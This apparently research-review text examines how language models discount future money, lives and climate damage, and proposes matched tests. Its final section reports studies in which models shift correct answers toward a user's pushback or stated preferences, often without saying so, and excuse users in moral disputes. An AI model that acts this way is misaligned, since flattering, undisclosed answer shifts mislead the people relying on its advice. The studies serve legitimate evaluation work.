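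*Function-coherent gambles* (2025) describes a form of discounting in which the rate depends on the amount, while the shape over time stays the same at each reward level. A model that followed such a rule might be easy to predict. But unless it also treated ten vouchers the same as a single bundle of those ten, a user could get different advice by splitting the same money into smaller amounts.

For the sign effect, the tester can describe one debt in two ways. An employer owes a user $2,000 today and another $2,000 in a year, and will automatically deduct a debt from one of the two payments:

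- As a loss: would you rather pay $1,000 out of today's money, or $1,060 out of next year's?
- As a forgone gain: would you rather receive $1,000 today and $2,000 in a year, or $2,000 today and $940 in a year?

Both descriptions offer the same options. Someone who discounts losses at 3 percent and gains at 10 percent would pay today under the first description, because 6 percent is too much to pay for a postponement. Under the second, they would take the extra $1,000 today and give up $1,060 next year, which is the same postponement they refused under the first. Neither dread of the debt nor a shortage of cash can explain the difference, because the debt and the cash are the same in both.

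The delay/speed-up asymmetry is the hardest of the three to defend in advice. A user might have a reason to keep to the expected date, such as rent due that day, but if the prompt rules out such plans, it shouldn't matter whether the $100 was "originally due" today or next year. A tester should also include a version with no default, because a model that always sticks with the default could otherwise seem patient or impatient depending on which default the tester chose.

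### Changing both amounts by the same factor

To test for a magnitude effect, the tester multiplies both sums by the same number, so that a choice between $100 today and $110 in a year becomes one between $1,000 today and $1,100 in a year. Waiting earns 10 percent in both cases, so a chooser who applies the same discount rate to all sums must answer both the same way. If the tester raises only the later sum, from $110 to $150, the return on waiting rises from 10 to 50 percent, and the test becomes a monotonicity check. GPT-5.4 passed a check of this kind by choosing to wait more often for $300,000 than for $100,000.

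Most published experiments on language models can't show the effect because they never vary the smaller sum independently of the return. Fish and colleagues always offered $100 now, and Mazeika and colleagues always offered $1,000. Mazyaki and colleagues kept the later payment at 20 cents, and the model whose answers they print switched to waiting when the sooner payment fell from 17 to 16 cents. Requiring a premium of between 18 and 25 percent to wait three extra weeks implies an annual rate of roughly 280 to 390 percent. This could reflect a very high discount rate or a fixed premium of three or four cents, about what a person might want for the bother of waiting. Multiplying both sums by 1,000 would distinguish the two explanations. A model that required only a few extra cents would wait for $200 even if the sooner payment were $199, while one with a very high discount rate would still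 take $170 over $200.

The same test could show whether a fixed 56-cent charge explains GPT-4o's high one-month rate, as suggested earlier. If it does, the one-month rate should be about 71 percent a year for $10 and 6.7 percent for $1,000. If the rate stays at 12.7 percent for both, a fixed charge can't be the reason.

*Sparks of Rationality* varied the stakes, with later sums of $25, $55 and $85. The sooner sums ranged from $11 to $24 for the $25 group and from $35 to $80 for the $85 group, so the groups offer similar but not identical returns. The published curves combine all three groups. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise report one value of k for a 27-item questionnaire that includes both smaller and larger rewards. Both teams could look for a magnitude effect in the answers they already have.

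Mráz and Shenk come closest to the right design. They paired $100 now with eight later sums, from $100 to $10,000, then multiplied both sums in each pair by 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4, 2, 6 and 8, so the immediate payment ranged from $30 to $800. With 12 delays, this made 768 prompts. They wanted to separate the effect of the ratio between the sums from the effect of particular dollar figures, so their main measure pools all eight sizes. The average ratio of about 2.7 quoted earlier for Qwen3-32B comes from this pooled measure, without activation steering (altering the model's internal signals to change its choices). A model that required a ratio of 4 for the four smallest sizes and 1.8 for the four largest would have nearly the same average.

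The heatmaps in their appendix also average over size, so they don't show whether the model has a magnitude effect. Qwen3-32B chose the later payment in 54.7 percent of the 768 answers, which must be 420 answers. If size had never mattered, the model would have given the same answer for all eight sizes of each offer, and the total would be a multiple of eight. It isn't, so at least one answer changed when only the size did. Random variation can't be the cause, because the model ran at temperature zero. Rounding could be, if the researchers turned a sum like $30.30 into $30 and so changed the ratio. The total also doesn't show whether larger sums made the model more patient or less.

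### The experiment that is missing

A search found no measurements of either effect in language models from 2025 and 2026. An older benchmark, *CogBench* (2024), has prompts for both. It offers the model $500 now or a larger sum in 12 months, repeats the question with $5,000, and then repeats it with the model paying $500 instead of receiving it. The prompts include the model's earlier answers, though, so a new experiment should ask each question in a separate conversation.

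A test could use immediate sums of $10, $100 and $1,000, with waits of one and five years. For each sum, the later amount would imply an annual return between −20 and 300 percent, in one-point steps between 1 and 10 percent and wider steps elsewhere. The range includes negative returns because a fixed cost can make it sensible to pay a small bill early even when waiting would reduce it. Every prompt would describe the same user, who has ample savings and no debts, and every payment would be certain. The tester would ask about both receiving and paying each sum, first with the original dates and then with both dates moved a year later. With 19 returns, that makes 456 prompts. Asking each one 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the runs, would produce about 9,000 short answers.

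*Why wait?* (2026) treats a loss that grows over time as the mirror image of a growing reward. Someone with a 5 percent discount rate should take $100 now rather than $104 in a year, but pay $104 in a year rather than $100 now. A coherent model without a sign effect therefore gives opposite answers to the two versions of nearly every offer. A model that chooses "now" in both may have missed the word "pay", so the tester shouldn't read its answer as patience about losses.

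Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Rate on receipts as sums grow | Rate on payments as sums grow | Both dates a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all money | Constant | Constant, same as for receipts | No change |
| Fixed cost of waiting | Falls | Rises | Size and sign effects disappear |
| Diminishing returns | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Imitation of people | Falls | Below the rate on receipts | Size effect may disappear |

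The five-year wait is another check on the fixed cost, because a one-off charge matters less when spread over more years. With a $2 charge and a true rate of 5 percent, the inferred rate on receiving $10 would drop from 26 percent over one year to 8.9 percent over five.

Imitation and the fixed trouble of keeping track of a payment both make the rate on receipts fall with size, so the tester may need a further change to separate them. The tester can add that the user's bank will handle everything automatically, which removes the trouble. If the model then applies the same rate to $10 and $1,000, it was probably allowing for that trouble. If it still applies a much higher rate to small sums, the voucher and debt questions would test whether its advice about the same money changes when only the description does.

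## Money, lives and climate damages: when one rate should hold and when it should not

The voucher and debt questions compare money with money. Advice about vaccines, pollution or sea walls also involves lives and landscapes. A model can discount these at different rates from money without contradicting itself, as long as it gives later wellbeing the same weight whether that wellbeing comes from money, survival or a clean river.

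### How one stance produces several rates

Suppose pure time preference is 1 percent a year, η is 1.5 and consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate for money of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent, while the rate for wellbeing is 1 percent. With continuous compounding, a dollar received in a century has about 1/55 of the weight of a dollar today, and a unit of wellbeing in a century has about 1/2.7 of the weight of a unit today.

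After a century of 2 percent annual growth, people consume about 7.4 times as much, so an extra dollar adds only about a twentieth as much to their wellbeing. Discounting wellbeing at 1 percent a year multiplies that twentieth by 1/2.7, which gives the future dollar a weight of about 1/55, the same as discounting money at 4 percent. If a life saved in a century contains as much wellbeing as one saved today, lives should also be discounted at 1 percent. A model that discounted money at 4 percent and lives at 1 percent would therefore be coherent.

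*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future utility from discounting the utility of other people who will be alive later. A 40-year-old who would rather have good health now than at 70 is choosing between two periods of one life. A government that saves people today instead of people not yet born is choosing between different people, and it can't justify that choice by citing the 40-year-old's preference.

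Environmental goods can have a lower rate still. Venmans and Groom (2019) describe "dual discounting", which gives environmental quality its own version of the Ramsey rule:

r_E = δ + η_E × g_E

Here g_E is the growth rate of environmental quality, and η_E measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as the environment improves. If the environment is deteriorating, g_E is negative and r_E may be too. With δ = 1 percent, η_E = 2 and a decline of 1 percent a year, r_E is −1 percent. A hectare of wetland a century from now then counts 2.7 times as much as a hectare today, because wetland will be scarcer.

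In their experiments, Venmans and Groom found that η_E depended on the comparison. It was 3 when people compared places at the same time, 2 when the future environment was degraded, and 1.4 when it was greener. If people have no single η_E, a model trained on human writing may not have one either.

A tester must also check whether the model is discounting hectares or their dollar value. If the discount rate is 4 percent for money and −1 percent for wetland, the dollar value of a hectare must rise by 5 percent a year. With continuous compounding, a hectare worth $100 today would be worth about $14,800 in a century, or $272 in today's money when discounted at 4 percent. A model that left out the rising price and discounted $100 at 4 percent would get $1.83. A model that included the rising price but discounted at −1 percent instead of 4 percent would get about $40,000.

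### Should wellbeing itself count for less later?

Ramsey, whose 1928 paper gave the rule its name, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit developed the case against discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing distance in time with distance in space, since nobody thinks a death matters less because it happens farther away. Discounting deaths at even 5 percent a year makes one death today outweigh a billion deaths about 425 years from now.

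Parfit accepted that we often have good reasons to give a later outcome less weight, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of future people. But none of these reasons gets stronger by a fixed percentage every year. He argued that a decision-maker should apply each reason directly, where it holds, instead of using the date as a stand-in for all of them.

One reply is that humanity may go extinct, and nobody will benefit from a policy if nobody is alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on earlier models in which a constant risk of death or extinction produces exponential discounting without any other motive. This risk can justify a positive δ without giving anyone's wellbeing less weight, but the size of δ then implies a forecast of humanity's survival. A rate of 0.1 percent a year implies a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the century, while a rate of 1 percent implies only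 37 percent. If a language model's answers justify δ = 1 percent this way but elsewhere put the risk of extinction this century at 5 percent, those answers are inconsistent.

In another reply, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discounts future people's utility only because events such as explosive growth or human disempowerment could make the effects of today's policies impossible to forecast. If those effects were certain, future people would count the same as people alive today. This is also a discount for uncertainty, so it should disappear when a prompt states the outcome as certain.

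Kinship is a harder case because most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, and our ties to later generations get weaker. But a parent's special concern doesn't justify caring less about strangers in 2126 than about strangers today. Parfit argued that any discount should depend on the relationship rather than the date.

The remaining objection, based on Arrow's calculation, is that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. Parfit replied that a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice would meet this objection directly. A planner could accept such a limit and still count a later headache as just as bad as an earlier one. The limit also does not affect a choice between two programmes that cost the present generation the same, and most survey questions about lives present this kind of choice.

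### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about all three inputs to the Ramsey rule. Swapping the inputs one group at a time shows which disagreement matters most for $100 of damage a century from now:

| Pure time preference | η and growth | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 0.1% | Stern | 1.4% | $24.66 |
| Nordhaus, 1% | Stern | 2.3% | $10.03 |
| Stern, 0.1% | Nordhaus | 4.1% | $1.66 |
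| Nordhaus, 1% | Nordhaus | 5.0% | $0.67 |

Replacing Stern's δ with Nordhaus's removes more than half of the value. Replacing η and growth removes over 90 percent.

The two economists also chose their inputs in different ways. Stern started from an ethical argument and allowed a positive δ only to account for the chance of extinction. Nordhaus chose values that would reproduce the returns people earn on investments. A practical argument for his approach is that a dollar invested at 5 percent grows to $148 in a century, while a dollar spent on a climate project that returns 1.4 percent produces $4 of benefits. If the aim is to help people in 2126, it looks better to invest the money and leave it to them.

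That argument works only if someone invests the money and passes it on to the people whom climate change harms. No such fund exists, and $148 may be poor compensation for something money can't replace. Market returns also reflect how living people trade off their own consumption, and people not yet born have no part in those trades. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) concludes that the choice of rate is both an empirical question about the future economy and a normative one about equity between generations. Market data alone therefore can't settle which rate a model should recommend.

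In 2018, the economist Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 experts on social discounting. The median recommended long-run rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. They disagreed more about the components of the rate, such as pure time preference, for which the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent.

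Climate modellers often handle this disagreement by running their models with several rates. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the mean rate recommended by economists as its benchmark, then repeats the analysis with the mean suggested by philosophers and with the pure time preference from DICE-2016, a version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) calculates a separate social cost of carbon (the dollar damage from one more tonne of carbon emissions) for each of 79,272 survey respondents, based on their time and risk preferences.

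A model that gives a range of climate discount rates is therefore following expert practice. The range is a problem only if the model picks a different rate from it each time someone rewords the question.

### Must lives and money share a rate?

Some health economists and government agencies use the same discount rate for money and lives. NICE, which guides health policy in the UK, discounts both the costs and the benefits of treatments at 3.5 percent. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) gives the best-known argument for this. It shows that if a planner discounts money but not lives, postponing a life-saving programme can always seem to improve it.

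Suppose $1 million can save ten lives this year. If the planner invests the money at 4 percent, it will grow to $1.04 million by next year, enough to save 10.4 lives. A planner who doesn't discount lives prefers 10.4 to ten and waits. Next year the planner faces the same choice and waits again, and so on forever, so the programme never saves anyone. If the planner discounts lives at 4 percent, the 10.4 lives are worth exactly ten today, and there is no longer a reason to wait.

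More generally, let i be the return on invested money, c the yearly growth in the cost of saving a life, and d the discount rate for lives. For small rates, waiting looks better whenever

i − c > d

Keeler and Cretin note that the paradox arises only if the ability to save lives doesn't diminish too quickly over time. With i = 4 percent and d = 1 percent, it disappears if costs rise by at least 3 percent a year (c ≥ 3 percent). Costs could rise that fast as a health service uses up its cheapest opportunities, but they won't necessarily do so.

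The argument also holds only if the planner can carry over unspent money. If a government must choose today between two programmes and loses any money it doesn't spend, it can't invest and wait, so the return on investments gives it no reason to discount lives saved later.

Even where waiting is possible, the conclusion doesn't follow. If waiting one year would save 10.4 people instead of ten, that may be a good reason to wait a year. Waiting forever would be absurd, but a planner who doesn't discount lives can reject that plan because it saves nobody. The example shows that there may be no best date to spend the money, not that a death in 2126 is less bad than a death today.

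Keeler and Cretin also mention an older argument that lives and money must have the same discount rate if the dollar value of a life never changes. But with the inputs from the start of this section, the value of a life rises by 3 percent a year, because each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. A life worth $10 million today would be worth about $201 million in a century. Discounting that at 4 percent gives $3.7 million, the same as discounting $10 million at 1 percent. The planner will therefore make the same decisions by discounting all dollar values, including the rising value of a life, at 4 percent or by discounting dollars at 4 percent and lives at 1 percent.

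Decisions about a person's own risks are closer to decisions about money. Cropper and Sussman (1990) note in *Valuing Future Risks to Life* that, in the standard model of lifetime saving, people discount future risks to themselves at the interest rate on consumption. Someone who can save for a safer car in ten years has no reason to pay the full price for that safety now. A model advising this person should use the interest rate, which wouldn't conflict with using a 1 percent rate for the lives of people not yet born.

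### What people do

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, when the government could afford only one. The first would save 100 lives now and the second 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive or the chosen one less so, which narrowed the range for each person's discount rate.

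The median respondent regarded 2.3 lives in five years as equivalent to one life today, a discount rate of 16.8 percent a year. The median rate was 7.4 percent over 25 years and 3.8 percent over a century, which makes one life today equivalent to about 44 lives in a hundred years. Over five years, the median rate for money was 20 percent, close to the rate for lives. People who always took $10,000 today over a larger later sum had higher discount rates for lives.

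The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. About 47 percent preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 in a century, while roughly 10 percent would rather save fewer lives in the future than more lives now.

These rates include much more than pure time preference. In the poll with horizons of 25 and 50 years, Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who always chose the present why they did so. About 31 percent said technology would provide other ways to save people later, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. The first group had in effect rejected the premise that the later programme was needed. A language model's answer to the same question would be just as hard to interpret.

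Other studies found different rates for different goods. *Valuing the Future* (Chapman and Elstein, 1995) reported two experiments in which people used different rates for health and money, although both rates were lower for larger outcomes and longer delays. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, matched the goods more carefully by making the environmental outcomes temporary, so that the benefit came at a definite time, and by asking people to consider only their own preferences. One question offered a choice between 21 days of cleaner air now and a longer period of cleaner air a year from now.

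The 65 people in their first study valued $250 today the same as $337.50 in a year, and 21 days of cleaner air now the same as about 31 days in a year. The difference between these rates wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people the study could have detected only a large one. Their second study recruited 118 people from the American zip codes with the worst air. It again found no significant difference between the discount rates for money and air quality, but people discounted health gains more than either and health losses less.

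Even when the group averages matched, a person's rate for money often predicted their rate for clean air only weakly. The correlation between individuals' rates for monetary gains and for air-quality gains was 0.68 in the first study, but only 0.26 in the second and 0.21 in the third.

Most of these studies assumed that twice as much of a good is twice as valuable. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) avoided this assumption in *Discounting health and money*. They asked 505 people in the Paris region to imagine 20 years of mild back pain and to choose between relief in the early years and relief in the later years. A computer moved the point dividing the two periods until the person was indifferent between them. If someone finds relief in the first seven years as good as relief in the last thirteen, the two periods have equal total weight, however much the person dislikes back pain. The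 same people also made this kind of choice about a 20 percent rise in purchasing power.

The median discount rate was 2.2 percent for health and 6.5 percent for money. With constant discounting, these rates would split the 20 years into two equally valued parts after about nine years for health and seven for money. Diminishing returns can't explain this gap, because the method removes their effect. Investment might explain it, since people can save extra purchasing power but can't save a month without back pain for later. The money rate was also close to market interest rates.

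The table compares the rates for gains. For Hardisty and Weber, it shows the simple annual rate over one year.

| Study | Delay | Money | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 5 years | 20% | Lives 16.8% |
| Hardisty and Weber, first study | 1 year | 35% | Air quality 45% |
| Hardisty and Weber, second study | 1 year | 58% | Air quality 45%, health 77% |
| Attema and colleagues | Up to 20 years | 6.5% | Health 2.2% |

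Even the rate for money varies by a factor of nine. Hardisty and Weber measured a rate of 35 percent for a $250 lottery prize in one study and 58 percent for the same prize in the next, perhaps because they changed the format and recruited different people. They conclude that researchers should compare goods within one study rather than take each good's rate from a different study.

### Recited rates and implied rates

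No published study appears to have measured a language model's discount rate for lives or for climate damages. The experiments in *Utility Engineering* and *EconEvals* used money, as did the questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave their models.

The most closely related studies measure models' opinions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether models' answers about longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority, favour the future or the present. One question is whether policymakers should rely on numerical estimates of existential risk. Another model, GPT-4.1, classifies the position in each answer. But a model could consistently favour the future in its answers and still choose saving 100 lives now over saving 300 in 25 years.

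In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), Bina, Luong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score climate policies that American local governments were considering. Rankings based on its scores roughly matched those from an informed assessment. This is some evidence that the scores reflect knowledge of the subject, but you can't infer a discount rate from a ranking. Two advisers, one discounting at 1.4 percent and the other at 5 percent, might both rank insulation above electric buses but disagree greatly about how much to spend on either.

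Existing results for money can't serve as a baseline for a discount rate measured on lives. *LLM economicus?* gave models choices between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and found that all of them discounted more steeply than people. Two years later, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite with newer models and a different questionnaire. If a tester compared a rate for lives with either result, the difference might come from the model or the questions rather than from the switch to lives.

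Models are also trained on the literature on discounting, and their answers may repeat it. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two Qwen models play a patient in treatment for heroin use, the discount rate k rose by a factor of about 1.6. Among real people, k was about twice as high in heroin patients as in controls. In both roles the models discounted the future much less than people did, so they reproduced the direction of the published difference but not the published rates. In a conversation printed by Mazyaki and colleagues, a user asked a model how it knew where it would switch between two payments. The model answered that it had simulated a plausible human pattern based on behavioural economics. That explanation may itself be a guess, since it is not a record of how the model chose.

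To check whether a model's choices match the discount rate it recites, a tester can ask for each in a separate conversation. The tester could ask "What annual rate should a government use to discount lives saved in the future?" in one, and in the other pose Cropper and colleagues' question of whether to save 100 lives now or 200 in 25 years. Suppose the model recommends 2 percent but chooses the 100 lives. At 2 percent, 200 lives in 25 years are worth about 122 today, so it should have chosen the later programme. Its choice implies a rate above 2.8 percent.

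A model could also recite the choice itself. In the 1994 survey, the median respondent wanted about six lives in 25 years, or about 44 in a century, for each life today. If a model switches near those numbers at those delays but follows no similar pattern at 17 or 40 years, it has probably learned the published answers. The tester should therefore use delays and scenarios that don't appear in well-known studies.

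### A matched test

A better test would use the same delay and the same ratio for all three goods. A regional council must choose today between two programmes that cost the same. It can afford only one, and it can't save or invest the budget. Each pair offers 100 units this year or X units in 40 years:

- Money: $100 million for residents to spend this year, or X million inflation-adjusted dollars for the residents of that time.
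- Lives: a programme that saves 100 people this year, or one that saves X people in 40 years.
- Climate damage: keeping the sea off 100 hectares of wetland for one year, starting now, or off X hectares for one year, starting in 40 years.

The tester varies X to find the indifference point for each good, then changes one background condition at a time. Unless the prompt specifies otherwise, incomes, population and total wetland area stay the same, and both programmes are certain to work. The table gives the X at which a coherent chooser would be indifferent, using the illustrative values from earlier: δ = 1 percent, η = 1.5 for money and η_E = 2 for wetland.

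| Background condition | Money | Lives | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Incomes grow 2% a year | 495 | 149 | 149 |
| Total wetland shrinks 1% a year | 149 | 149 | 67 |
| Later programme has a 0.5% yearly risk of failure | 182 | 182 | 182 |

A tester doesn't need to know the model's δ or η in advance. Whatever δ is, the three numbers in the first row should match, and here δ is ln(1.49) / 40, or 1 percent. Comparing the money figures in the first two rows then gives η, since ln(495 / 149) / (40 × 0.02) = 1.5. A model would have an intertemporal stance if its answers also matched what these two estimates predict for a new case. If incomes grow by only 1 percent a year, the rate for money should be 2.5 percent and the indifference point $272 million.

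The prompt has to fix several details that affected people's answers. Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds, so both programmes should save people of the same age and life expectancy. The prompt also has to say whether people visit the wetland. In *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, Gong, Krantz and Weber found that people discounted the use of an environmental good more than money, but the value of its mere existence about as much as money.

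Some of a model's mistakes may come from misunderstanding the economics. Fish and colleagues handled a similar problem by telling models which interest rate to apply. Here the tester can tell the model that the council discounts wellbeing at 1 percent a year and uses η = 1.5, then check whether it gets the numbers in the table. If it gets them right with these inputs but shows no consistent pattern without them, it can apply the method but lacks a stable stance of its own. If a model's money choices fail the monotonicity check, as most models' choices did in *Sparks of Rationality*, it has no money rate to compare with the others.

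The last variation changes how the prompt describes the people whom the later programme would save. It could describe them as the residents' own great-grandchildren, as strangers who will move to the region, or as "X fewer deaths in the region's mortality statistics". The prompt should make clear in all three versions that these are real people whose deaths the programme would prevent.

"Future strangers" and "statistical deaths" describe the same loss, so a model that required 150 of the first but 400 of the second to match 100 lives today would fail the test. Descendants are different because a family may reasonably favour its own. To separate that preference from the effect of time, the tester can ask how the model weighs relatives against strangers when both are alive today. If it treats one relative as equivalent to two strangers today, it should do the same for people alive in 40 years.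 In a public programme, the council would need a reason to favour residents' families. If a model favoured them without one, its mistake would be about impartiality rather than time.

Several other results would count as failures:

- The indifference points differ between goods when nothing changes, by more than repeated runs can explain.
- Income growth raises the number of future lives required from 149 to 495. The model would be applying the rate for money to lives, and the postponement argument can't excuse it because the council can't invest its budget.
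- A risk of failure changes the answer for money but not for lives, although the prompt gives the same risk for both.
- The model says that future lives count equally but chooses 100 lives now over 140 in 40 years, with every other reason for discounting removed.

A model can coherently discount money and lives at different rates when incomes grow, and it can coherently apply a negative rate to a shrinking wetland. It could also reasonably use a lower rate for a public vaccination programme than for a user's own medical treatment. A model that gave identical rates in every row of the table would look more consistent than the coherent chooser, but it would be ignoring information in the prompt.

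## Does the stance move toward what the user signals?

People who ask a chatbot for advice often reveal which answer they want. Someone deciding whether to cash in a pension may mention a large bill, say they have never been good at waiting, or sound fed up. Some of these signals, but not all, are good reasons to recommend the sooner option, so a change in the model's answer isn't by itself a failure.

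Sycophancy is an unjustified shift in the model's judgement toward what the user appears to want. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, the model moves toward it, and the answer becomes less accurate, less independent or less willing to correct the user. The last condition is hard to check for choices about time, because there is usually no correct discount rate. The tester has to check instead whether the cue is relevant to the choice.

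### Which signals should change the answer

The table lists five kinds of signal, from the most explicit to the least.

| Signal | Example | Choice about the user's own money | Choice that affects strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Give the long term more weight" | Should change the answer | Should change it if the user has the authority to set the policy |
| Assigned persona | "Answer as a finance minister would" | Should change it to fit the role | Should change it to fit the role |
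| Fact about the user | "I owe $3,000 at 25 percent" | Should change the answer | Should not |
| Stated opinion | "Waiting ten years for anything is silly" | Some evidence of the user's tastes | Should not |
| Hint in tone | "Ugh, ten years?" | Weak evidence, worth a follow-up question | Should not |

A more forceful signal isn't necessarily a better reason. A user who mentions in passing a debt at 25 percent interest gives the model a better reason to favor the sooner payment than one who insists that waiting is silly.

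The user's circumstances stop mattering when the consequences fall on someone else. Suppose the user with the debt sits on a town council that is considering a flood barrier. The debt is irrelevant because the council's budget won't pay it off. A flood that injures ten strangers in twenty years is just as bad whether or not a councillor owes money or hates waiting. Facts about the strangers could change the answer, such as whether they plan to move away before the flood.

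Even for the user's own money, impatience should make little difference if the user can borrow and save freely, because which payment is better then depends on the interest rate. The user's patience matters more for things they can't trade, such as relief from pain.

### Obeying an instruction to think ahead

Mazyaki and colleagues tested the most explicit signal on 12 models. They told each model that it needed to be future-oriented or, in other runs, present-oriented. Each model then gave its switching point in the choice described earlier, between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week, which the researchers converted into a discount factor. They define a model's manipulability as:

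M = average factor when told to be future-oriented − average factor when told to be present-oriented

The largest possible value was 0.95 − 0.62, or 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, moved the wrong way and discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The ranking matters less than the measure because newer models have since overtaken all of these.

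The list of payments limits what the measure can detect. A factor of 0.95 means the model waits even when waiting earns only one extra cent, since 19 / 20 = 0.95. Over three weeks, that is a discount rate of about 89 percent a year with continuous compounding. A model could therefore reach the future-oriented end of this scale while valuing a dollar a year from now at 41 cents.

GPT-4o's reversal could come from confusion about the answer format. The models had to reply with only the number of the question at which they switched, and a lower number meant more patience. A model that answered without working through the list might have linked "future" with a higher number. Mazyaki and colleagues also report that GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question, so some of the reversal may be noise.

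Some researchers count movement toward what the user signals as a merit, and propose manipulability as a performance measure for assistants that adapt to their users. A tester looking for a stable stance might count the same movement as a failure. But obeying an instruction isn't sycophancy, because the user has openly asked for a different weighting of present and future and knows that the answer will reflect it. A model that ignored the instruction would be failing at the task, even if its stance looked stable.

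Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial, so they would get a perfect score for stability and zero for manipulability. They might have a firm preference, or they might give a stock reply to any list of this kind.

An instruction to be "future-oriented" doesn't specify a rate, so it is also unclear how far a model should move. The competency test in *EconEvals* avoided this by stating an exact rate. With a vague instruction, a tester can only check that the model moves in the right direction and returns to its usual rate in a new conversation without the instruction.

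### Playing someone else

An assigned persona is also an instruction, but the model must infer how patient the character would be. When Mazyaki and colleagues cast DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini as a finance minister, both leaned toward waiting. When the prompt described a national disaster with scarce resources, both leaned toward the sooner payment. The disaster prompt gives an ordinary reason for impatience, because people short of essentials need money now.

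None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. The researchers treat this as a shortcoming, and it would be one if the aim were to reproduce survey results from each place. In advice it may be a virtue, since a model that assumed a user was impatient because of their nationality would be relying on a stereotype.

The heroin-patient persona used by Rios-Sialer and colleagues made both Qwen models less patient when they answered without written reasoning. When they reasoned in writing, they interpreted the character differently and their answers diverged. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and explained that delaying gratification might help its recovery. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today and called this impulse control, though no positive discount rate can explain the choice.

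In the same role, the smaller Qwen3-4B took $20 today over $400 in a week. On 24 of the 27 questions, its answer stayed the same for every later sum tested, up to 20 times the immediate one. The smaller model seems to have drawn on stories about craving, and the larger one on stories about recovery. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call these persona effects unreliable and don't claim that the effects extend to other model families.

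Detailed personas can also have almost no effect. Cook and colleagues had models play 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job, education and personality, in the job-search problem they used to estimate patience. Personas explained only 0.6 to 6.2 percent of the variation in behaviour, depending on the model. For Gemma 3 they explained 1.3 percent, compared with about two-thirds when the same model decided how to share a sum of money.

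The models may have been right to ignore the personas here. The job-search prompt told the worker to maximise lifetime income, and knowing that someone is a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas doesn't change which wage achieves that. However, as described earlier, the estimated patience of most of these models did change when the problem was about selling an asset, which a tester who varied only the persona would have missed.

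### Opinions and hints

No published study appears to have measured whether a user's opinion changes a model's discount rate. The closest evidence concerns factual questions, financial analysis and moral judgement.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) added a user's mistaken opinion, with no supporting argument, to prompts that asked factual questions. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. Describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Treating the opinion as evidence could justify some agreement, but a model that did so should have given more weight to an advanced user's opinion than to a beginner's.

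In finance, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on questions about company filings. In some runs, the user rejected the model's first answer, either with or without proposing a wrong alternative. In others, the prompt included invented details of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models on one of the two benchmarks:

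| Model | Question alone | Neutral text added | After pushback | User's preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 87–91% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69–83% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 71% | 24% |

The figures in a company's accounts don't depend on who is asking, so the preferences gave the models no reason to change their answers. GPT-5.2 lost four points when the researchers added neutral, irrelevant text, so only the remaining 34 points of its drop can be attributed to the content of the preferences.

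Zhao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, accept that a model might deliberately depart from the standard answer to suit a user, as long as it does so openly. They therefore recorded how often the models acknowledged that the user's preferences had influenced their answers. These three models did so in only 26 to 49 percent of cases.

The effect also depended on the setting. GPT-5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly when it got the preferences through a memory tool instead of the prompt. On the second benchmark, which required the models to find the information themselves, adding preferences to the prompt didn't lower Claude Opus 4.5's score. These models now have successors, and the results may not carry over to them.

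Moral judgement is closer to the question of how much future people count. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Seven models each judged the posts independently and also replied to the people who wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict least, but it still excused the user in 27.7 percent of the cases where its independent judgement had blamed them. It never changed its verdict in the other direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes.

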